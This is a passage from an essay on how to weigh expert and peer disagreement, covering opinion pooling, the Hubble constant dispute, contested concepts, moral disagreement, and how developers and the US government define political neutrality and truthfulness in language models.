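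Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* takes an intermediate position, the total evidence view, which holds that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and everyone's opinions about it. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to her colleagues, who all independently tell her it is flawed. She should become less confident even though the proof is sound, so her colleagues' opinions should have some effect on what she believes.

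But Kelly thinks the equal weight view makes people's opinions count for everything. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20% for some hypothesis. One person correctly arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%, as if it made no difference who had read the evidence correctly. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, and two people who have both misread it arrive at 70% and 90%. The equal weight view seems to make it reasonable for them to settle on 80% just because they have learned each other's opinions.

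Christensen replies that the view covers only one piece of evidence, a peer's opinion. Someone can respond correctly to that opinion and still be unreasonable because she has misread the rest of the evidence. The total evidence view is hard to use in an argument between two people because each will think the evidence favors their own answer, though any advice to follow the evidence has this problem.

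The evidence in a dispute is easier for an outsider to use, and a language model reading about a dispute is usually an outsider. Christensen agrees with Kelly that if a third party sees that the evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim, and then learns that one peer says 20% and another 80%, the third party should end up below 50%, the average of the two. On either view, a system that can judge the evidence should do so and use the experts' opinions to check its own reading, rather than simply average them.

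### Disagreement about disagreement

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, sets out the objection that if peers should suspend judgment on any claim they disagree about, and they disagree about this rule, then they should suspend judgment on the rule.

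Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that the view that we should give ground when others disagree can lead to incoherent advice if it applies to every subject. He recommends giving ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that nobody has given a good reason for this exception. Dixon adds that philosophers will almost certainly disagree about any reply to the charge, so people who hold the view would have to suspend judgment on the reply too.

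At most, the charge shows that nobody should be confident that the view is true. Dixon grants that it does not show the view is false. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends the view by separating it from the broader question of whether evidence that your thinking may be faulty should change your beliefs about the subject. Justin considers that question open, but argues that if the answer is yes, the view probably follows. Either way, Ana should recheck the bill.

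Another worry is that people would have to give up their opinions on everything controversial. Elga answers that people rarely count their opponents as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. This answer avoids general agnosticism, but it lets each camp recognize only its own members as peers, much as the truth discovery programs came to rely on flight websites that shared bad data.

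### A novice facing two experts

Ana knows as much arithmetic as Ben, but most people who consult experts know much less than the experts do. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, and a large text corpus contains some of each:

| Kind of evidence | What a corpus contains | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
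| The experts' arguments and replies to each other | Papers, reviews and published debates | Raw data and objections that nobody wrote down |
| Agreement from other experts | Many statements of opinion | Whether those experts judged for themselves |
| Other experts' ratings, including credentials | Degrees, jobs, prizes and book reviews | Confidential references and referees' reports |
| Interests and biases | Employers and funding statements | Undisclosed payments and biases a whole field shares |
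| Track records | Old predictions and later results | Failed predictions that nobody followed up |

Novices usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this some evidence of greater expertise, though a skilled debater can give the same impression. The alternative is to assess the issue yourself, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes as extremely unpromising because the experts have the advantage of training. Assessing the issue directly is more promising for language models. One that can prove new theorems is not a novice in mathematics and can check a disputed proof itself. It is closer to a novice when the dispute depends on what happened in a laboratory.

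Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when a second expert's agreement is worth nothing. Suppose expert X endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so X's endorsement multiplies the odds by four. If expert Y then endorses it too, that multiplies the odds by

*P*(Y endorses it | X endorses it and it is true) / *P*(Y endorses it | X endorses it and it is false).

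If Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y always agrees with X, even though Y is then exactly as reliable as X.

Y's agreement with X can be evidence even if Y doesn't work independently. Suppose Y reads X's argument, looks for flaws, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right but only 45% of the time when X is wrong. Y's agreement then doubles the odds that X is right. The strength of a consensus therefore depends on how many of the people who repeat a claim would have noticed if it were false. Few of the hundreds of authors who cited the 1980 letter about opioids seem to have looked at it closely enough.

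To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader who knows that a drug company funded a report still has reason to treat its praise with more caution.

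Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Today only specialists can judge whether the prediction is correct, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Novices can therefore confirm that astronomers have expertise without acquiring any themselves. They can then place some trust in the people those astronomers have trained or recommended.

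A corpus of dated documents is well suited to checking experts' predictions against outcomes, because it contains far more of both than a juror or patient could look up. Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to match predictions with outcomes, but developers could do so deliberately. The method works less well for questions that no outcome is likely to settle, such as what caused a prehistoric extinction.

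Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that someone choosing between two chatbots that disagree has a similar problem. Bell suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, while remembering that they probably aren't. Track records work well for chatbots too, because chatbots can be tested on questions with known answers. A polished argument is weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a person, as Magnus's objection about style implies.

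### What summaries of opinion leave out

Suppose two experts start out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true, and after studying it each says it is 80% likely. If their evidence is independent, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together it multiplies them by 16, which makes the probability about 94%. If they read the same data in the same way, the second opinion adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

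Their starting point matters too. If both began at 90%, each must have found evidence against the claim to end up at 80%. The odds began at 9 to 1, and each expert's evidence multiplied them by 4/9. If the evidence was independent, the combined odds are 9 × (4/9)², or about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. The same pair of opinions can therefore justify 94%, 80% or 64%, and a reader who has only the two figures can't tell which. People outside a field are often in this position, as are the researchers in Mayo-Wilson's model of science, who exchange conclusions but not data with other specialties.

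Statisticians have several rules for combining probabilities, known as opinion pools. The linear pool is a weighted average,

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂,

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The geometric pool raises each expert's probability for an answer to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. If one expert says 90%, the other says 50% and they have equal weight, the linear pool gives 70%. For the geometric pool, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the combined odds are √(9 × 1), or 3 to 1, which is 75%.

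Each rule has an advantage that the other lacks. Suppose both experts learn a new fact that is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Their probabilities fall from 90% and 50% to 50% and 10%, and the linear pool of the new probabilities is 30%. Pooling the original opinions first, which gives 70%, and then updating on the new fact gives 21%. The geometric pool gives 25% in either order.

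The linear pool does better when a question has several possible answers. Suppose two doctors each think there is a 50% chance that a virus caused an outbreak. One gives 40% to a bacterium and 10% to a poison, and the other gives 10% to a bacterium and 40% to a poison. The geometric pool puts the probability of a virus at 56%. If the question had been only whether the cause was a virus, the same rule would have given 50%. The linear pool gives 50% in both cases, because its figure for a virus depends only on what each doctor said about a virus.

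In the 1980s, statisticians proved that these two advantages are incompatible when there are at least three possible answers. Among rules that give zero probability to anything all the experts rule out, the only exception is adopting one expert's opinions and ignoring everyone else's.

Neither pool can turn two opinions of 80% into 94%, so both are too cautious when experts have independent evidence. In Christensen's example, someone is 92% confident of an answer, after allowing for a possible mistake, and learns that a peer is 91% confident of it. Averaging would lower her confidence slightly, but she should become more confident because someone else has checked the question and agrees. For this reason, people who combine forecasts often push the average away from 50%, by an amount based on past questions. They could make a better correction if they knew how correlated the experts' errors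 were. A system with access to the underlying studies can do better still by combining the evidence itself.

### A verdict, a probability or a map

On a disputed factual question, a system can output a verdict, a probability, or an account of who holds which view and why. A good test case is the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. It is how much faster galaxies recede, in kilometers per second, for each additional megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) of distance.

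One way to find the universe's expansion rate starts from the afterglow of the Big Bang. If the standard theory of cosmology is right, the Planck satellite's data imply a rate of 67.4 kilometers per second per megaparsec, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The other way is to measure the distances of galaxies using pulsating and exploding stars. In 2022, a team led by Adam Riess used this method and got 73.0, with an uncertainty of 1.0. The gap is about five times the combined uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

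In 2025, Wendy Freedman's team published a value of 70.4 with an uncertainty of about 1.9, based partly on data from the Webb telescope, and argued that the standard theory might survive. Riess's team attributed the lower figure to a small selection of galaxies. Later that year, a larger group combined many distance measurements and got 73.5, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The conflict between the two approaches was unresolved at the end of 2025.

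Each kind of output needs something different to be correct:

| Output | Example | What makes it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The value is about 73. | The value really is about 73. |
| Probability | There is a 75% chance that the value is above 70. | The evidence supports 75%, and about three-quarters of claims given that figure turn out to be true. |
| Map | Planck's data imply 67.4 if the standard theory is right, while Riess's team measured 73.0. | It reports the positions and reasons accurately and omits no important ones. |

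A verdict is the most useful output when the evidence settles the question. The evidence available in 2025 did not show which approach in this dispute had gone wrong, if either had, so a verdict could be correct only by luck.

A probability can express that uncertainty, but calculating a good one requires knowing how the sources depend on each other. Riess's and Freedman's teams used some of the same exploding stars, so their results aren't independent. The choice of pooling rule also matters. If we treat the Planck result and Riess's 2022 result as bell curves and give them equal weight, the geometric pool is a single curve centered on 68.5, with an uncertainty of 0.6. That center is more than four times Riess's uncertainty below his result and more than twice Planck's uncertainty above the Planck result. The linear pool keeps two separate peaks, which better describes what a neutral reader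 should believe.

A map of the disagreement can include a possibility that any single figure, such as an average of about 70, leaves out. The Planck figure is what today's expansion rate should be if the standard theory is right, not a direct measurement of it. Both groups may therefore have measured correctly, in which case the theory is incomplete.

A system trained on text is also best placed to get maps of expert opinion right, because they describe what people have written. Anyone can check a map against the papers, even while the experts still disagree. But an accurate map may leave the reader no closer to the truth. In 1543, it would have shown nearly all scholars disagreeing with Copernicus. A map can also mislead by giving fringe positions as much space as well-supported ones. To avoid this, a system has to judge which experts assessed the evidence for themselves and how good that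 evidence is. If it leaves that judgment to readers, they face the same problem as Goldman's novice.

For an open question like the Hubble constant, the best output is therefore a description of the competing positions, with a probability and the observations that would change it. The middle claim doesn't require a verdict here. A confident answer of 73 km/s/Mpc in 2025 would have gone beyond the evidence, even if it later proved right.

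Nobody can yet score a model's probabilities on the Hubble constant, but researchers could score them on disputes that have ended, using models trained only on text from before the answer was known. One dispute would prove little, since even a good forecaster sometimes gives the right answer a low probability, but several hundred would show how well calibrated a model was.

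## Questions that may have no single answer

Cosmologists disagree about the Hubble constant, but they agree that it has a value. Other disputes may continue because they have no answer, in which case no amount of text can supply one. These disputes are often hard to identify because people argue about tastes, words and moral principles much as they argue about facts.

### Four kinds of contested question

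Some contested questions have an answer, but the evidence is too thin to establish it. Estimates of how many people lived in the Americas in 1491 run from under 10 million to more than 100 million. Nobody took a census, so historians work backward from later counts and guess what share of the population epidemics had killed by then. If 10 million people were left, the original population was 20 million if epidemics had killed half of it, and 100 million if they had killed 90%. Although only one number is right, the best a system can do is give a range with probabilities.

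The answers to other questions depend on a definition. There are 193 countries if a country is a member of the United Nations, and 195 if the two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine, also count. Someone who counts every government that controls its own territory would add Taiwan. The number under each definition can be learned from text, but "How many countries are there?" has no single answer until someone picks a definition.

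People who agree on the facts and the definitions can still disagree about values. Suppose a hospital has one liver for two patients. A transplant would raise the younger patient's life expectancy from five years to 30, and the older patient's from six months to ten years. Doctors who accept these numbers may still disagree about who should get the liver. Those who want to gain as many years of life as possible would choose the younger patient, who would gain 25 years, while the older patient would gain nine and a half. Those who want to help whoever would die soonest without a transplant would choose the older patient.

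For other questions, such as whether licorice is tasty, many philosophers doubt that any fact exists. Someone who loves licorice and someone who can't stand it can agree about its ingredients and about what "tasty" means, and neither seems to have overlooked anything. A poll would show how many people like licorice, but not that the rest are mistaken.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2011 that we can test whether a dispute is about words by forbidding the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Two people who argue over whether Taiwan is a country may agree about who governs it and which states recognize it. If they still disagree without the word "country", they are probably arguing about whether more states should recognize Taiwan, which depends largely on values.

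### The death penalty, claim by claim

Most public disputes mix these kinds. People who argue about the death penalty make claims such as:

1. The death penalty deters murder.
2. An execution is murder by the state.
3. The lives that executions save are worth the risk of killing innocent people.
4. Some murderers deserve to die.

The claim that the death penalty deters murder is true or false in any given country and period, but American data don't show which. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of studies and concluded that they did not show whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect.

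Whether an execution is murder depends on how murder is defined. A lawful execution isn't murder if murder means unlawful killing, but it is if murder means any deliberate killing of someone who poses no immediate threat. Neither definition shows that executions are wrong, but opponents use the word because it strongly suggests that they are.

The claim about risk combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. Suppose 100 executions would prevent ten murders and kill two innocent people. Leaving aside the deaths of the guilty, someone who counts all innocent deaths equally would accept the executions, but someone who thinks it more than five times as bad for a state to kill an innocent person as to fail to prevent a murder would reject them. A system can calculate this threshold, but it can't determine by arithmetic which side of it is right.

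People may believe that some murderers deserve to die even if executions prevent no murders, so no statistic bears on this claim. Some philosophers think the claim is objectively true or false. Others think there is no fact about what anyone deserves. If they are right, the question of whether a country should have the death penalty may have no objectively true answer, even if we know exactly how many murders it prevents.

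### Essentially contested concepts

People can accept several definitions of "country", but they resist doing so for words that express praise. In 1956, the Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie called the ideas behind such words essentially contested concepts. He imagined a game like bowling in which the team that plays best is the champion, but there are no judges. Some supporters value speed most, and others accuracy or spin. Each group calls its own team the champion and tries to persuade the others.

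According to Gallie, a concept of this kind expresses approval and has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different ways. Its meaning can change with circumstances, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. To rule out mere confusion, he also required that all sides look back to a shared example or tradition, and that their rivalry plausibly help to develop it.

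Democracy was one of his examples. Whether Switzerland was a democracy in 1960 depends on the definition. The Polity dataset, widely used in political science, gives it the top score from 1848 onward because the score is based on how governments gain and use power and largely ignores who can vote. But Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, so the Switzerland of 1960 does not meet any definition that requires votes for all adults.

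Critics object that if two sides apply different standards, they are using one name for two concepts and have no real dispute. Gallie answered that the example both sides share keeps it a single concept. A better objection is that a long argument may still end. Hardly anyone today would call a new constitution fully democratic if it excluded women, so that part of the argument over democracy is nearly settled.

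A model that has learned the most frequent definition of "democracy" will take a side on what the word means without anyone noticing. If it says Switzerland is a democracy, a reader can't tell that another common definition gives the opposite answer. A system that can recognize contested words can easily fix this, because the corpus contains the rival definitions and the arguments for each.

### Disagreement without error

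Max Kölbel (2004) defined a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes something, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Arguments about taste seem to be like this. But there is a short argument that such cases are impossible:

1. Ann believes that licorice is tasty, and Bob believes that it isn't.
2. Either licorice is tasty or it isn't.
3. If it is, Bob believes something false. If it isn't, Ann does.
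4. Anyone who believes something false has made a mistake.
5. Therefore, Ann or Bob has made a mistake.

One response is to accept the conclusion and say that licorice either really is tasty or really isn't, and that somebody has bad taste. Another, called contextualism, is that Ann and Bob each mean "tasty to me". Then neither is mistaken, but they don't disagree either, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

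Kölbel tried to keep both the disagreement and the lack of fault by making truth relative to a perspective. Ann and Bob believe contradictory things, but each belief is true from the believer's own perspective. Kölbel counts a belief as a mistake only if it is false from that perspective.

John MacFarlane developed a different version, in which the truth of a claim about taste depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it. He gives the example of a child who loves fish sticks, calls them tasty, and grows up to dislike them. If the child had only meant "tasty to me now", the adult would have no reason to take the claim back. But adults often say "I was wrong, they're not tasty", and MacFarlane's theory explains why. He is wary of the word "faultless", because Ann's and Bob's beliefs are each false by the other's standards.

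Isidora Stojanovic objected in 2007 that relativism doesn't account for real disagreement either. If Ann and Bob both understand that truth in matters of taste varies with the assessor, each can accept that the other has spoken truly by his or her own standard, so they have nothing to argue about. If they don't understand this, they are confused about what their own words mean. Some philosophers therefore suggest that the conflict is about something else. Perhaps Ann and Bob are negotiating over which standard to use, for instance because they have to buy one bag of candy between them.

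Under most of these theories, a model can't extract the one correct answer to "Is licorice tasty?" from text. But it can learn objective truths about people, such as how many like licorice and what else those people like. It can then predict fairly well whether a particular user will like it. Matching frequencies in the text is a weakness when most sources have a date wrong, but it is roughly the right approach here.

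### Moral disagreement

Whether ethical questions have a single answer matters much more. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that there are no objective moral values, partly because moral codes differ so much between societies and periods. He knew that disagreement alone doesn't prove this, since scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because they draw uncertain conclusions from limited evidence, whereas he thought people disagree about monogamy mostly because they live in different ways, and approve of it because they live monogamously. He concluded that moral disagreement is easier to explain if moral beliefs reflect ways of life than if everyone is perceiving the same moral facts, most of them very badly.

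Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts, reply that many moral disputes rest on other disagreements. Two people may both want fewer deaths but disagree about whether executions deter murderers. Realists add that self-interest distorts moral judgment, as it did among slave owners, whose views don't cast doubt on the wrongness of slavery. Another reply is that philosophers disagree about nearly everything, including whether Mackie was right. If lasting disagreement shows that there is no fact, then there is also no fact about whether Mackie was right.

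Mackie anticipated a related reply, that people everywhere share a few basic principles and apply them to different circumstances. He answered that people judge many things right or wrong because of an immediate response rather than by reasoning from a principle.

Whether moral questions have a single answer depends largely on whether people would still disagree if everyone were fully informed and impartial. In the 1990s, Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent US employers letters from an imaginary job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North, but the regions responded similarly to an applicant who had stolen a car. Some philosophers take this as evidence of a disagreement about honor that would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The evidence is suggestive, but a moral realist can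 reply that attitudes to honor developed where the law was weak and men needed a reputation for fighting back, so the difference may still rest on a belief about circumstances.

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about such questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which had 1,785 respondents. About 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. About 44% favored the view that aesthetic value is objective, and 41% favored the view that it is subjective. About 75% thought capital punishment impermissible and 18% permissible, but no major theory of what makes acts right attracted much more than a third of respondents. So philosophers agree about some moral cases much more than about the reasons. The majority for moral realism is weak evidence that it is true, because philosophers all read much the same books and their answers can't be checked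 against observation, as predictions of eclipses can.

What a system could learn about ethics from text depends on which view is correct:

| View | What makes a moral claim true | What text could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Arguments and judgments that are evidence of the fact, along with shared biases |
| Constructivism | People reasoning under fair conditions would accept it | What people value, and so perhaps what they would accept |
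| Relativism | It follows from the standards of a person or society | Each set of standards and what follows from it |
| Expressivism | Nothing in the ordinary sense, since the claim expresses an attitude | Which attitudes people have and what changes their minds |
| Error theory (Mackie's view) | Nothing, so no claim that an act is right or wrong is true | Only what people believe |

If moral realism is correct, ethics resembles the case of Copernicus. In 1688, a small group of Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. Their main argument was the Golden Rule, which nearly every reader claimed to accept. A system trained on the writing of the time could have derived the same conclusion, although most texts took slavery for granted and enslaved people could publish very little. But defenders of slavery quoted the Bible too. A system designed only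 to make the corpus consistent could have rejected either the acceptance of slavery or the idea that the Golden Rule applies to everyone. A realist has to explain how the system would determine which to reject.

### Models trained on truth that leaned left

One experiment found an unexpected link between learning facts and taking sides on values. It used reward models, which score text so that developers can train an assistant toward higher-scoring responses during post-training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to give true statements high scores and false ones low scores, then used them to score political opinions.

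The facts came from four collections: TruthfulQA, school science questions, claims about people and things in Wikipedia, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by AI. The researchers trained models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, on each collection separately. The opinions were 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 wrote in a similar style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher.

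The lean varied by topic. The table shows how much higher, on average, the models trained on facts scored right-leaning statements than left-leaning ones, so negative numbers mean a preference for the left. The scores have no natural unit, but their sizes can be compared with each other.

| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
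| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, and they still got these results after removing it. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones share some wording, such as more uses of "not". A simple program that learned only from short sequences of words leaned the same way on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that part of the result. The program showed no clear connection on the other three collections.

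The truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed is a more plausible explanation for the models' left lean than left-leaning statements being true more often. If the kind of writer who gets science right also tends to hold certain political opinions, a model that learns to reward such writers on science may reward their opinions as well. Nobody has tested this on these models. Differences in truth may contribute to the lean on climate change, where the factual evidence is strong. But the lean was over three times as large on labor unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and the models' scores favored the right on the death penalty. The wording of the test statements could also have favored one side, since another language model wrote them.

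A reward model must score every statement, and these models had no way to mark one as neither true nor false. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on uncontroversial facts can change how a model ranks opinions, but it provides little evidence about whether the opinions the model prefers are correct.

### How developers define neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions that run from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

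- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Emotional questions from the liberal side skewed answers more than those from the conservative side.

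OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. The test also left out web search, where the choice of sources can bias an answer as much as its tone can.

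Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair presents the same kind of task from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model did the grading, but GPT-5's grades matched its grades 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed answers that were neutral only because they avoided the request.

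Both companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the scores are out of date. The definitions are more interesting than the scores, and the two tests measure different things. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike but be useless, so both companies count refusals as a fault. Neither test checks whether the facts in an answer are true.

Musk's companies emphasize truth instead. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* recalls his promise that Grokipedia would be a "massive improvement" on Wikipedia. Grok writes and maintains the articles. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported in February that Grok had also become the main source of suggested edits, which it then reviewed itself, so its approval provided little independent check. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing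 Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that none of the six million articles changed from April 24 until at least early August. Editing had resumed by October 1, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese report on the site's new version. A month later, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found the site good at finding obscure details despite its many errors.

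### What the US government requires

The US government requires both truth and neutrality from the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order of July 23, 2025, sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and accurate and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples, a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures, broke both principles.

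In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of a model's training and test results. They may also ask how the developer has instructed the model to respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. The guidance expires after two years unless the government extends it.

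The wording has changed as officials have tried to write the principles into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, repeated both principles in its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and named DEI as a dogma. Its June draft dropped the mention of DEI but made the duty stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The version it issued that fall requires only "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers and no longer bans partisan judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The agency can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". By contrast, the Pentagon's October 20 memo makes compliance with both principles mandatory, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon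 issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Accuracy and balance

The two demands conflict when the evidence favors one side of a political dispute about facts. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, which many American conservatives doubt. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, which surprises many environmentalists. In both cases, a truthful answer will look partisan to somebody. Anthropic's test has the same problem, because it checks whether both answers in a pair offer similarly strong evidence, and sometimes one side doesn't have evidence as strong as the other's. Anthropic does list factual accuracy as a separate aim, though, and a user who asks for the best case for a policy isn't asking whether the policy is right.

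The executive order makes the conflict harder to avoid by counting "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Suppose a user asks whether American employers discriminate by race. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large US companies and found in 2022 that those with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to report such findings. Whether they show systemic racism depends partly on how the term is defined, and what to do about them depends on values. A defender of the order can say that it forbids only promoting the concept, not reporting the evidence, but a cautious company might avoid the subject altogether.

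The case for balance is strongest on questions of values. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but has no special authority on how much a lost year of school matters. Chatbots also have so many users that even a slight bias pushes many people the same way, whereas the biases of different newspapers partly cancel out. Someone who has heard only a weak version of an opposing view is in a poor position to reject it, as John Stuart Mill argued in 1859.

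Giving two sides equal attention can mislead people about facts. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had stopped doing so. Reporting how many experts take each side may not fix this. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people who saw the exact numbers became worse at telling whether experts largely agreed or were divided when they also read one comment from each side.

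Developers could weigh factual claims by the evidence and balance opposing views only on questions of value, but they would still have to decide which moral questions are open. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". This is a sensible rule for a company that doesn't want to impose its morality on its users, but a chatbot that followed it in 1850 would have presented both sides on slavery, because there was no moral consensus about it in the United States.
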